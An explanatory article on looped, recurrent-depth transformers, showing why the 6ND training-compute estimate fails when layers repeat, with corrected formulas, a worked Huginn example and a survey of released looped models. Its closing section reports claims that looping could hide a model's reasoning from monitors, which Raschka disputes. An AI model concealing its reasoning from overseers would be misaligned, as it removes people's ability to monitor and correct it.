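# Recurrent depth and the gap between a model's parameter count and its compute

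## Parameters, layers and what it means to run a layer twice

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all large ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. People usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters and use that number to estimate how much computation it needs. This works well for most transformers, but not for models that run some of their layers several times for each piece of text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Training it took nearly as much computation per piece of text as a conventional model with 32 billion parameters would need.

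### What a parameter costs

A parameter, or weight, is a number in a model that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The lookup table for this step, called the embedding, also holds parameters, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) left them out of a model's stated size because the results then fell on cleaner curves. Many later papers do the same.

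A layer takes in one list of numbers per token and returns a revised version of each list. It consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In the common layout, a layer of width d has about 12d² weights, a third of them in attention. At width 640, that is about 4.9 million weights per layer, or 98 million for 20 layers.

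A forward pass is one run through the stack, from tokens to prediction. Engineers measure its compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all of this compute is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies each weight by an input number and adds the product to a running sum, so each weight takes two FLOP per token. Using a trained model, called inference, requires only forward passes.

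Training adds a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that each matrix needs two further products of the same size, one to find the adjustment to its own weights and one to carry the error signal to the layer before it. These add four FLOP per weight per token to the forward pass's two, which gives the common estimate of 6ND for the training compute of a model with N parameters and D training tokens.

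This arithmetic assumes that each weight is used once per token. That is true of a standard dense transformer, so the parameter count and the FLOP per token can each be calculated from the other. Attention is a small exception because it also compares tokens with one another, which involves no weights, but in training these operations stay minor until the number of tokens in the text is about eight times the model's width. Mixture-of-experts models are a larger exception. They store many alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and send each token through only a few, so they do less computation than their parameter count suggests. Looped models do more computation than their parameter count suggests because they use the same weights several times per token.

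### The looped design

A looped model runs a block of layers several times in one forward pass, with the same weights each time. It usually has three parts: a prelude of a few ordinary layers that run once, a recurrent block that runs r times (r is the loop count), and a coda of a few ordinary layers that run once and make the prediction. *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (2026) describes this layout as the predominant one among existing looped models.

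Geiping and colleagues write it as four steps, where x is the input text, P the prelude, R the recurrent block and C the coda:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The prelude turns the text into an internal representation e. The block then revises a working state s repeatedly, and the coda turns the last state into probabilities p for the next token. On every loop, the block receives e again along with its own previous output. Designers call this input injection. In Geiping and colleagues' version, a small extra matrix merges the two before the block's layers run.

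The injection matters a good deal. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained one looped model with the injection and one without it, using the same compute. The first reached a loss of 2.79. The second ended at 7.40, so it had hardly learned anything. Adding e to the state worked almost as well as using the extra matrix. The random starting state is optional, since they got a slightly lower loss by starting from e itself.

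The number of layers a token actually passes through is the effective depth:

effective depth = prelude layers + r × block layers + coda layers

A model with two prelude layers, a recurrent block of four layers and two coda layers stores eight layers. Running the block r = 4 times gives an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20, and r = 32, a setting that Geiping and colleagues used, gives 132. The stored weights are the same in both cases. The unique parameters, N, are the total number of stored weights, with each counted once however often the model uses it. The looped share, f, is the fraction of N in the recurrent block, here about one half.

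Schwethelm and colleagues built a family of models in which the gap between parameter count and compute widens as the loop count rises. All the models are 640 wide and have an effective depth of 20, but those with more loops use a smaller block.

| Loop count r | Prelude + r × block + coda | Effective depth | Unique parameters | Extra FLOP per token from injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not looped) | 20 distinct layers | 20 | 98.3 million | none |
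| 2 | 2 + 2 × 8 + 2 | 20 | 59.8 million | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 | 20 | 40.2 million | 3.3% |
| 8 | 2 + 8 × 2 + 2 | 20 | 30.3 million | 6.7% |

The last model has less than a third of the parameters of the first and does slightly more computation. A designer can also increase the computation while keeping the parameter count almost the same. The same researchers calculated that a wider, 20-layer model with 1,136 million parameters uses 3.1 billion FLOP per generated token. Running its middle 16 layers eight times raises the parameter count only to 1,146 million, but raises the computation to 20 billion FLOP per token.

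### Visible reasoning and new layers

Looping is easy to confuse with chain of thought, which also uses more computation on a problem. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps as text before it answers. Each written token requires one more forward pass of the ordinary size, so the number of tokens rises while the FLOP per token stay the same. Looping raises the FLOP per token, in training as well as when the model answers, and leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

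Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, calls written reasoning "horizontal" and looped reasoning "vertical", and argues that the vertical kind saves memory. A model that writes its reasoning must store results for every token so far in a key-value cache. Chen measured that cache for 64 reasoning tokens on a 24-layer model and found it two to three times the size of the entire looped core in the study. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of looping, because Chen's model returns a single answer without generating text and so needs no such cache. A looped model that does write text needs one, and by Schwethelm and colleagues' accounting it grows with effective depth, from 0.71 gigabytes per text for the wide 20-layer model above to 4.71 for its looped version.

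The two approaches can be combined, and in theory they overlap. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a looped model can reproduce T steps of written reasoning with T loops.

The other technique is to add layers. As Saunshi and colleagues put it, a block of k layers looped L times has the parameters of a k-layer model and the FLOPs of a model with k × L layers. New layers bring new weights, so each can learn its own operation, while a loop repeats the same one. The deeper model can do anything the plain looped one can, since it could hold L identical copies of the block, but the looped model can't do everything the deeper one can.

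How much accuracy a model loses by repeating one layer instead of using different layers depends on the task. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers. One layer run once got none of the sums right, one layer run 12 times got 99.6% right, and 12 different layers got them all right. Addition suits a loop because the model has to repeat one short procedure. Predicting ordinary text also requires stored knowledge, and the same researchers found that looped models did worse at it than conventional models with equal FLOPs.

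### Scaling laws and "compute-optimal"

Comparisons of this kind need a common yardstick, and the usual one is a scaling law: a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted theirs to more than 400 models:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

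L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponents are well below one, and each doubling of N or D reduces the loss by less than the last.

Schwethelm and colleagues' fit for their non-looped models has E = 1.56, A = 58, α = 0.251, B = 150 and β = 0.267, with A and B only loosely determined. For 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.56 + 0.57 + 0.32 = 2.45. Doubling the parameters and halving the tokens keeps the training compute the same by the 6ND estimate but lowers the predicted loss to 2.42, so the first split of the compute was not the best one.

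A model is compute-optimal when no other split of the same training budget between parameters and training tokens would give a lower loss. At that point, one per cent more parameters would help as much as one per cent more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion as budgets grow, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla performed clearly better. This work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models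 on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

In this framework, N represents the model's capacity in the second term of the formula and also sets the compute per token in the budget, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as a function of N and D alone. Looping separates these two roles because compute per token then also depends on r, which does not appear in the formula. Only experiments can show whether a weight that runs four times adds more capacity than a weight that runs once.

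### Where the idea came from

Looping is older than today's large models. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with a single layer applied repeatedly. Earlier recurrent networks also reused their weights, but from one word of the text to the next. The Universal Transformer processes all positions at once and repeats over depth. It has no prelude or coda, and when the number of steps is fixed, it is equivalent to an ordinary transformer whose layers all share one set of weights.

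The Universal Transformer was designed to handle step-by-step problems better. After training on copying strings of 40 digits, it copied 35% of 400-digit strings perfectly, against 3% for a standard transformer. One version could stop early on easy words, using a halting mechanism that Alex Graves had introduced in 2016. On question-answering exercises, it averaged 2.3 steps per word when the answer depended on one fact in the story and 3.8 when it depended on three. Later variants have often dropped the halting mechanism, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

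Recurrence initially looked unpromising for general language modelling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent transformers performed slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter count but slightly worse at equal FLOPs. Compute was scarce, so the second result mattered more, and Saunshi and colleagues name this kind of shortfall as the main reason the field neglected looped models. Interest returned in 2025 with Huginn (Geiping and colleagues) and Ouro, both trained from scratch on ordinary text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than a dozen successors and describes recurrence as a third way to scale a model, alongside parameters and tokens.

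By that time, parameter counts and FLOP totals were also being used outside research. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, labels a model large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that some AI regulations also use. Developers often do not publish this figure, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, so outsiders have to estimate it from public information, and the parameter count is often the easiest thing to find. Which of the forecasts and rules based on these numbers assumed that a model uses each weight once per token?

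## Counting training compute when layers repeat

The most common estimate of training compute, 6ND, which the European Commission also uses, assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token in the forward pass. It therefore underestimates compute for looped models, sometimes by a factor of ten. The correction is simple but requires the loop count, which nobody can work out from the parameter count.

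### Where the six comes from

The factor of six comes from two FLOP per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the forward pass multiplies W by a list x of n inputs. Each of the m outputs takes n multiplications and about n additions, for a total of about 2mn FLOP.

The backward pass starts from an error signal g, with one number for each output. Multiplying g by the same matrix, turned on its side, costs another 2mn. Multiplying every element of g by every element of x, and adding the results to a running total over all tokens, costs 2mn again. The matrix has now cost 6mn FLOP for one token. Adding up all the matrices gives 6N per token and, over the whole run,

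C = 6ND

Training a conventional model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4×10²² FLOP. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves every figure. Epoch AI counts the pair as two, to match the way chip makers usually report speed.

Besides dense layers and weights that run once, the formula assumes that the context (the text the model handles at one time) is short relative to the model's width, because it leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. Schwethelm and colleagues' 20-layer model has 1,136 million parameters, so at 2N it should need 2.3 billion FLOP to generate a token. With attention and the output layer included, it needs 3.1 billion at a context of about 4,000 tokens and 5.3 billion at 16,000.

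A compute estimate also has to either include or leave out the input embedding and output layers. Looking up a token in the input table takes almost no compute, but the output layer scores every entry in the vocabulary, which requires a matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left out both. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving out the output layer lowers the compute counted for the non-looped baseline but not for an extra loop, so looping appears to add relatively more compute.

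### Counting every pass

For a looped model, split the unique parameters into N_once, the weights in the prelude and coda, and N_rec, the weights in the recurrent block. The forward pass uses the first group once and the second group r times. The backward pass has to go back through each loop separately, because the block received a different input each time, and the adjustments to the shared weights add up across loops. Each use of a weight therefore costs the full six FLOP, and

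C = 6·(N_once + r·N_rec)·D

The sum in brackets is the model's compute-equivalent parameters, the size of a non-looped model that costs the same per token. Dividing by 6ND shows how far off the ordinary estimate is. Since N_rec is f·N and N_once is (1 − f)·N, the ratio is (1 − f) + r·f, or

1 + f(r − 1)

| Looped share f | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 | r = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 8.75 |
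| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 12.25 | 24.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The error is smaller than the other uncertainties in most outside estimates when there are two loops, but larger than nearly all of them when there are 16 or more, unless the recurrent block is a small part of the model.

Published operation counts fit the formula well. In *LoopMTP* (2026), looped models with three to nine loops take 2.49 to 7.05 times as much compute as a non-looped model of the same size. With a looped share of 0.75, the formula gives 2.5 and 7.0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters that loops its whole stack of 24 layers, so f is close to 1. With four loops, training takes about four times as much compute per token as for a non-looped model of the same size, and 1.4 times as much as for a non-looped model with 3.9 billion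 parameters and 72 distinct layers.

Schwethelm and colleagues' wide model is a slightly harder test, because their count includes attention and the output layer. Looping its middle 16 layers eight times should multiply compute by about 6.6. Their figures give 6.4 at the shorter context and 6.5 at the longer one, a little lower because the output layer runs only once. Attention hardly affects the ratio, since every loop repeats it too. A long context therefore makes 6ND too low for both looped and non-looped models, and looping multiplies the larger figure that includes attention.

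Papers on looped models usually explain in an appendix how they count training compute. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports a model that runs its whole stack four times. The parameter count N includes each shared weight once, but the compute figure includes all four passes, at six FLOP per "participating weight". Multiplying the published N by 6D would therefore give about a quarter of the published compute.

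### When gradients stop early

Training a looped model takes a lot of memory, because the chip normally keeps the intermediate results of every loop until the backward pass reaches them. Many developers therefore use truncated backpropagation, in which gradients pass through only the last k loops. The earlier loops run forward only and cost two FLOP per weight instead of six. The recurrent block then costs 6k + 2(r − k) FLOP per weight, which simplifies to 2r + 4k:

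C = [6·N_once + (2r + 4k)·N_rec]·D

The prelude still takes six FLOP per weight, even though it runs before all the loops. Input injection feeds its output into every loop, so gradients reach the prelude from the last k loops.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 6ND for ordinary transformers and (6N₁ + 2N₂)·D for recurrent models. N₁ counts the weights with gradients and N₂ the weights that only run forward, with each weight counted once for every time the model uses it. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule with the two labels swapped. This rule is the formula above in another notation. Both papers call these repeated counts "effective" parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues use "effective" for the size of a non-looped model that would reach the same loss, and the two numbers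 can differ greatly.

A truncated run uses as much compute as a run with (r + 2k)/3 full loops, so this number can replace r in the correction factor. With r = 32 and k = 8, it is 16, so truncation halves the recurrent block's compute. Truncation can never reduce that compute by more than two thirds, because the forward passes remain. Schwethelm and colleagues truncated less, setting k to half of r. For a model with four layers outside the block and a four-layer block that runs four times, the formula gives a 27% reduction, close to the roughly 30% they report.

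### When the loop count changes

Many looped models vary the loop count during training. Geiping and colleagues draw a random one at each step so that the finished model can cope with different numbers of loops. Under full backpropagation, compute is linear in r, so only the mean matters, as *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* also notes. Under truncated backpropagation, the slope changes at r = k. A step with fewer than k loops backpropagates through all of them, so its backward pass is shorter than the formula gives. Using the mean therefore overstates the total, but only slightly if the loop count seldom falls below k.

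A deliberate change during the run matters more. The remedy is to split the run into phases and add them up:

C = 6·Σ Dⱼ·(N_once,ⱼ + rⱼ·N_rec,ⱼ)

where j numbers the phases and each phase has its own tokens, weights and loop count. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UpLoop*, built a training schedule on this sum. Their model starts with 4 layers, grows to 8 and then 16 by copying the layers it has already trained, and finally runs 4 of the 16 twice, for an effective depth of 20. The switches come after 9.7%, 23.0% and 44.3% of the training tokens. The average depth over the run is

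0.097 × 4 + 0.133 × 8 + 0.213 × 16 + 0.557 × 20 ≈ 16

which is the depth of a plain 16-layer model. The looped model and the plain one therefore have the same parameters, the same tokens and the same training FLOP. An outsider who knew only the final design would raise the 6ND estimate by about 20% and be wrong, whereas plain 6ND would be right by coincidence.

McLeish and colleagues gradually raised the mean loop count to 32 during training, which lowered the loss for a given amount of compute. If, for example, the count rose linearly from 1 to 32 over a whole run with k = 8, the recurrent block would use about 36% less compute than if it had looped 32 times throughout.

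Their models also began as conventional ones. One was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. They removed 6 of its 22 layers and looped 8 of the remaining 16. Epoch AI includes a base model's training in its compute totals, so the total here includes TinyLlama's original training, calculated as 6ND with all 1.1 billion parameters, or about 2×10²² FLOP. The looped formula applies only to tokens used in training after the conversion.

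### Huginn, worked in full

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, mostly in early December 2024. It has two prelude layers, a recurrent block of four layers and two coda layers, all 5,280 wide. By their rounded figures, the prelude and coda together have 1.5 billion weights, the recurrent block has 1.5 billion, and the embedding table, which is also the output layer, has 0.5 billion. The loop count was random, with a mean of 32 and a long tail of much higher values, and gradients went through only the last 8 loops. Training reached 795 billion of the planned 800 billion tokens.

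The ordinary estimate is

6 × 3.5×10⁹ × 8×10¹¹ ≈ 1.7×10²² FLOP

For the looped count, the weights in the prelude and coda cost 6 × 1.5 = 9 billion FLOP per token. The recurrent block costs (2 × 32 + 4 × 8) × 1.5 = 144 billion. Together that is 153 billion per token, and over 800 billion tokens

1.53×10¹¹ × 8×10¹¹ ≈ 1.2×10²³ FLOP

This is about seven times the 6ND figure. The output layer would add only 3 billion FLOP per token. Only the larger estimate exceeds 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which Epoch AI labels a model large-scale.

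The hardware figures offer an independent check. The run used 4,096 AMD graphics processors (GPUs) on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each GPU performed 52 to 64 trillion FLOP per second, and the whole system processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. Multiplying the speed by the number of GPUs and dividing by the token rate gives 2.1 to 2.2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, or about 1.7×10²³ for the run. (The paper's appendix gives the system's total speed in exaFLOP per second, but the figures only make sense as petaFLOP, a thousand times less.)

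| Estimate for Huginn | FLOP per token | FLOP for 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 2.1×10¹⁰ | 1.7×10²² |
| Operation count, gradients through 8 loops | 1.5×10¹¹ | 1.2×10²³ |
| Operation count if gradients went through all loops | 3.0×10¹¹ | 2.4×10²³ |
| GPU speed divided by token rate | 2.1–2.2×10¹¹ | 1.7×10²³ |

The GPU figure is about 40% higher than the operation count, and three omissions could explain the gap. The layer dimensions in the paper imply a recurrent block of about 1.64 billion weights, not 1.5 billion, and with the output layer the weights then account for 1.69×10¹¹ FLOP per token. To save memory, the developers also discarded intermediate results inside each loop and recomputed them in the backward pass (gradient checkpointing), which requires one more forward pass through the last eight loops and adds 0.26×10¹¹. Attention over 4,096 tokens adds about 0.20×10¹¹.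 The total is 2.15×10¹¹, within the range estimated from the hardware. Geiping and colleagues do not list their operations individually, so the close match may be partly luck, but the omissions are large enough to explain the gap.

The paper's own comparison, with a transformer of 32 billion parameters, implies about 1.5×10²³ FLOP for 800 billion tokens. This is between the simple operation count, which corresponds to about 26 billion compute-equivalent parameters, and the GPU figure, which corresponds to about 36 billion.

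The researchers also trained a twin with the same architecture on 180 billion tokens, but it went through the recurrent block only once. The formula 6ND is right for the twin's training compute. Excluding embeddings, the looped model used 8.5 times as much compute per token with the same number of weights, but the extra loops made it clearly better at mathematics and other hard tasks.

### The opposite error in mixture-of-experts models

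For a mixture-of-experts model, 6ND overestimates training compute if N is the total parameter count. If a model has 400 billion parameters and each token uses 40 billion of them, the overestimate is tenfold. Epoch AI says to count only the connections in the active experts. Geiping and colleagues call looped models "compute-heavy" and mixture-of-experts models "parameter-heavy", and suggest that looping is better for learning patterns of reasoning and mixture-of-experts for storing information. They expect future models to combine the two, and other groups have since trained looped mixture-of-experts models.

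In a model that is both sparse and looped, 6ND overcounts compute because of the sparsity and undercounts it because of the looping, where N is the total parameter count. The two errors happen to cancel if the model activates a quarter of its weights in each pass and loops its whole stack four times, but with eight loops 6ND would be half the true figure. In every case, training compute is 6D times the sum, over all weights, of the average number of times a token uses each weight, minus whatever truncation saves. In a dense model without loops, a token uses every weight once, so this reduces to 6ND.

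### Estimates from GPU hours

Training compute can be estimated from hardware without knowing the parameter count or the loop count. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, the chip's peak speed, and the utilization rate, which is the fraction of peak speed the run achieved. Utilization is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 GPU-days on one type of Nvidia GPU. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilization, that makes 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Looping has no direct effect on the estimate, because the chip performs each operation whether the weight is new or reused.

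Huginn shows how well estimating compute from GPU time works with rough inputs. Its training took 21 sessions of up to 12 hours on 4,096 GPUs, or at most 1.03 million GPU-hours. Each GPU has a peak speed of 192 trillion FLOP per second. With Epoch AI's usual utilization range, this gives 2.1 to 3.6×10²³ FLOP, somewhat more than the 1.7×10²³ calculated from the measured speed. Part of the excess is because some sessions lasted less than 12 hours and actual utilization was only 27% to 33%, at the bottom of the usual range. The estimate is still within about a factor of two and doesn't require knowing that the layers repeat, while 6ND is off by a factor of seven to ten.

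Looping can affect a hardware-based estimate of training compute through the utilization rate. A looped model has few weights for the work it does, so GPUs exchange less data and can spend more time calculating. Huginn reached 57% of peak speed on a single machine, but lost much of that across 512 machines because of network connection problems. A hardware estimate also includes work that an operation count usually omits, such as the recomputed passes in Huginn's training.

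Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating compute from hardware use whenever it has enough information, because the utilization rate is often a guess. This preference makes sense for conventional models, but for a looped model, the parameter count and number of tokens can be mistaken for enough information. Epoch AI's top confidence grade means the true value should lie within a factor of three of the estimate, with 90% probability. Applying the 6ND formula to Huginn's published size and token count would give an estimate well outside that range, even though both inputs are correct.

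Epoch AI's page on estimation gives the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute only for "non-recurrent dense models". The ratio doesn't hold for Huginn, whose forward pass takes 99 billion FLOP per token and whose backward pass, cut short after eight loops, takes only 54 billion. Tripling even the correct forward figure, as the standard method prescribes, would give almost twice the actual operation count.

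When both methods lack data, Epoch AI can infer training compute from benchmark scores by comparing a model with others whose compute it knows. Geiping and colleagues found Huginn roughly comparable on most standard benchmarks to OLMo-7B, a conventional model that took about 10²³ FLOP to train by the 6ND formula. This method would have given a close estimate for Huginn. But the estimate depends on how much a looped model gains from each FLOP, and Epoch AI fits its benchmark curves to other kinds of models.

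Counting a looped model's training operations therefore requires r, k and the size of the recurrent block, as well as N and D. If the developer publishes only N and D, GPU hours are the safer basis for an estimate, even if the utilization rate is a guess.

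## How many times released models loop, and who sets the number

Huginn's 32 loops are unusual. Most looped models released for practical use run their repeated layers two, three or four times, and some repeat only part of the stack, so a token passes through 1.4 to 4 times as many layers as the model stores. Developers who release a model's weights usually publish the loop count. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company discloses, and OpenAI has disclosed very little about GPT-6 Astra.

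### Loop counts in open models

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, is the simplest case. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes it in an article that Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a Chinese news site, translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model runs text through its 22 layers, then feeds the result through the same layers again. The developers found that a third pass improved the model, but not by enough to justify the extra computation.

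Running every layer twice less than doubles the compute that the published size suggests. Raschka puts the embedding and output layers at about a quarter of the 3 billion parameters. If those two are equal in size, 2.25 billion weights run twice, the output layer's 0.375 billion run once, and the embedding lookup takes almost no compute. That makes about 4.9 billion compute-equivalent parameters, or 1.6 times the published count.

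Ouro, from ByteDance, also repeats its whole stack, up to four times. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from scratch with one, two, three and four loops. They recommend two because the versions with more loops did worse.

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers, and it runs the middle 12 three times. Its active parameter count depends on whether the repeated layers are counted once or on every pass. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives about 26 billion stored parameters and 3 billion active ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), lists 5.4 billion active parameters because it counts all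 three passes, and puts the unique weights per text token at 3.1 billion. Its "active parameters" are therefore compute-equivalent parameters. By that measure, Inkling 2 Mini is five times smaller than Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same score on the company's index. Counting each weight once would make it almost nine times smaller.

The two figures differ by 2.3 billion because of two extra passes through the repeated block, so the block has about 1.15 billion weights, or 37% of those a token uses. Looping multiplies compute by about 1.7, less than the factor of 2 expected from the layer counts (48 run, 24 stored). Part of the difference is probably the output layer, which runs once. *Inkling 2 Mini*, a summary of the model card in the software directory TrustList, lists 3.4 billion active parameters and about one billion more for each extra pass, which also totals 5.4 billion.

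GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is by far the largest model with a published loop count. An outside developer has added loops to Alibaba's Qwen4-35B without retraining it.

| Model | Layers repeated | Loop count | Layers run ÷ layers stored | Training compute ÷ 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | 4 of 8 | 32 on average | 16.5 | about 7 |
| Ouro (1.4B) | 24 of 24 | up to 4 | 4 | about 4 |
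| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 of 22 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 if it looped throughout training |
| LoopCoder-v2 (7B) | all | 2 | 2 | about 2 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (26B, 3.1B active) | 12 of 24 | 3 | 2 | unknown |
| GLM-5.4 (750B, 40B active) | 28 of 78 | 2 | 1.4 | unknown; about 1.1 in a smaller test model |
| Qwen4-35B with added loops (3B active) | 16 of about 40 | up to 3 | 1.8 | about 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

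For mixture-of-experts models, N in the last column is the number of active parameters.

### GLM-5.4 and the ten per cent

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. Its first 26 layers run once, the next 28 run twice, and the last 24 run once, according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026), which takes the layout from a diagram in Z.ai's announcement. Nobody outside the company can check this because the weights are not public. Z.ai plans to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in *GLM-5.4*, Willison, 2026).

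The model is a converted version of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model without loops. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and 28.5 trillion pretraining tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 754 billion parameters in the published files, and Z.ai rounds to 750 billion for GLM-5.4. Repeating 28 of the 78 layers means each token passes through 106 layers, 36% more. If all layers take about the same compute, the model has about 54 billion compute-equivalent parameters.

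Z.ai converted a finished model into a looped one because looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones given the same training budget. When the model's middle layers were first run twice, the activations (the numbers passed between layers) grew from one pass to the next, and the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of the new result the model keeps for each token on each pass.

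The only controlled evidence comes from a smaller model with 30 billion parameters and the same architecture as the base. Z.ai compared a looped version with an unlooped one of the same size, and the looped version used about 10% more total training compute. It scored higher on all five benchmarks that Z.ai published:

| Benchmark | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 |
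| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33 | 47.67 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The 10% increase in training compute is consistent with a model that trained without loops and then had a short looped phase. If the 30-billion-parameter model repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, looping throughout training would have added about 36%. If the looped version first received all the training the unlooped one did, the extra 10% would be enough for about 7% more tokens, because each looped token takes 1.36 times as much compute. If both versions instead trained on the same number of tokens, the loop was active for roughly the last 28% of them. A model looped from the first step could also have used only 10% more compute if it repeated about a tenth of its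 weights, but that doesn't match the flagship's layout or Z.ai's account of converting a finished model.

Maier points out that the comparison isn't compute-matched, so the loop may not account for all of the improvement. With the exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted, ordinary pretraining on 7% more tokens would shrink the data term of the loss by only about 2%. But the extra phase may have used different material, such as worked mathematical solutions, which could raise an AIME score far more than the same amount of ordinary text. A control trained on the same extra tokens without the loop would separate the effect of the loop from that of the extra data.

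For the full-size model, 6ND with active parameters gives about 6.8×10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining the GLM-5 base. If conversion added the same 10%, the total is about 7.5×10²⁴. Applying GLM-5.4's loop count to all of the training would give 9.3×10²⁴, which is too high because most of the training happened before the model had a loop. A converted model therefore needs a smaller correction factor for training (here perhaps 1.1) than for use (1.36). Omitting either correction would cause a much smaller error than using all 744 billion parameters, which would overstate the base model's compute by a factor of almost 19.

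Z.ai also says that GLM-5.4 reaches "intelligence levels comparable to 2T-3T parameter models". Maier found no benchmark scores for the flagship to support this. Z.ai's documentation has only a comparison with the previous version, GLM-5.3, in which GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of the time, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. The documentation omits the tasks, the number of comparisons and the judges.

Looping alone is unlikely to explain a claimed gain this large. A conventional model with 106 distinct layers of the same kind would have about a trillion parameters, and it could do anything that GLM-5.4's 78 layers do with the loop. The models in the claim have two to three trillion. If GLM-5.4 does match them, much of the reason must be better training or data, or inefficiency in those models. The claim is about performance, so it can't be used to infer how much compute GLM-5.4 uses.

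### GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported, based on inside sources, that the model uses recurrent depth. Raschka quotes and disputes the outlet's claim that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning". Looping adds computation but doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and he thinks Astra's reasoning text is shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

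After the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded publicly to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody can monitor, according to Wallstreetcn. He said that current frontier models, including Astra, have computation graphs whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This leaves open whether Astra loops. A week after the release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

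The depth of a computation graph is the number of operations that must happen one after another, which in a transformer is roughly proportional to the effective depth. Pachocki's statement therefore implies a limit on how many layers a token passes through, but not on how many of them are distinct. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer count, but if it were 100, Astra could have an effective depth of up to 200 layers. It could reach that with 200 different layers run once, 100 run twice or 50 run four times. With N as the active parameters, 6ND would be right for the first design, half the true figure for the second and a quarter for the third.

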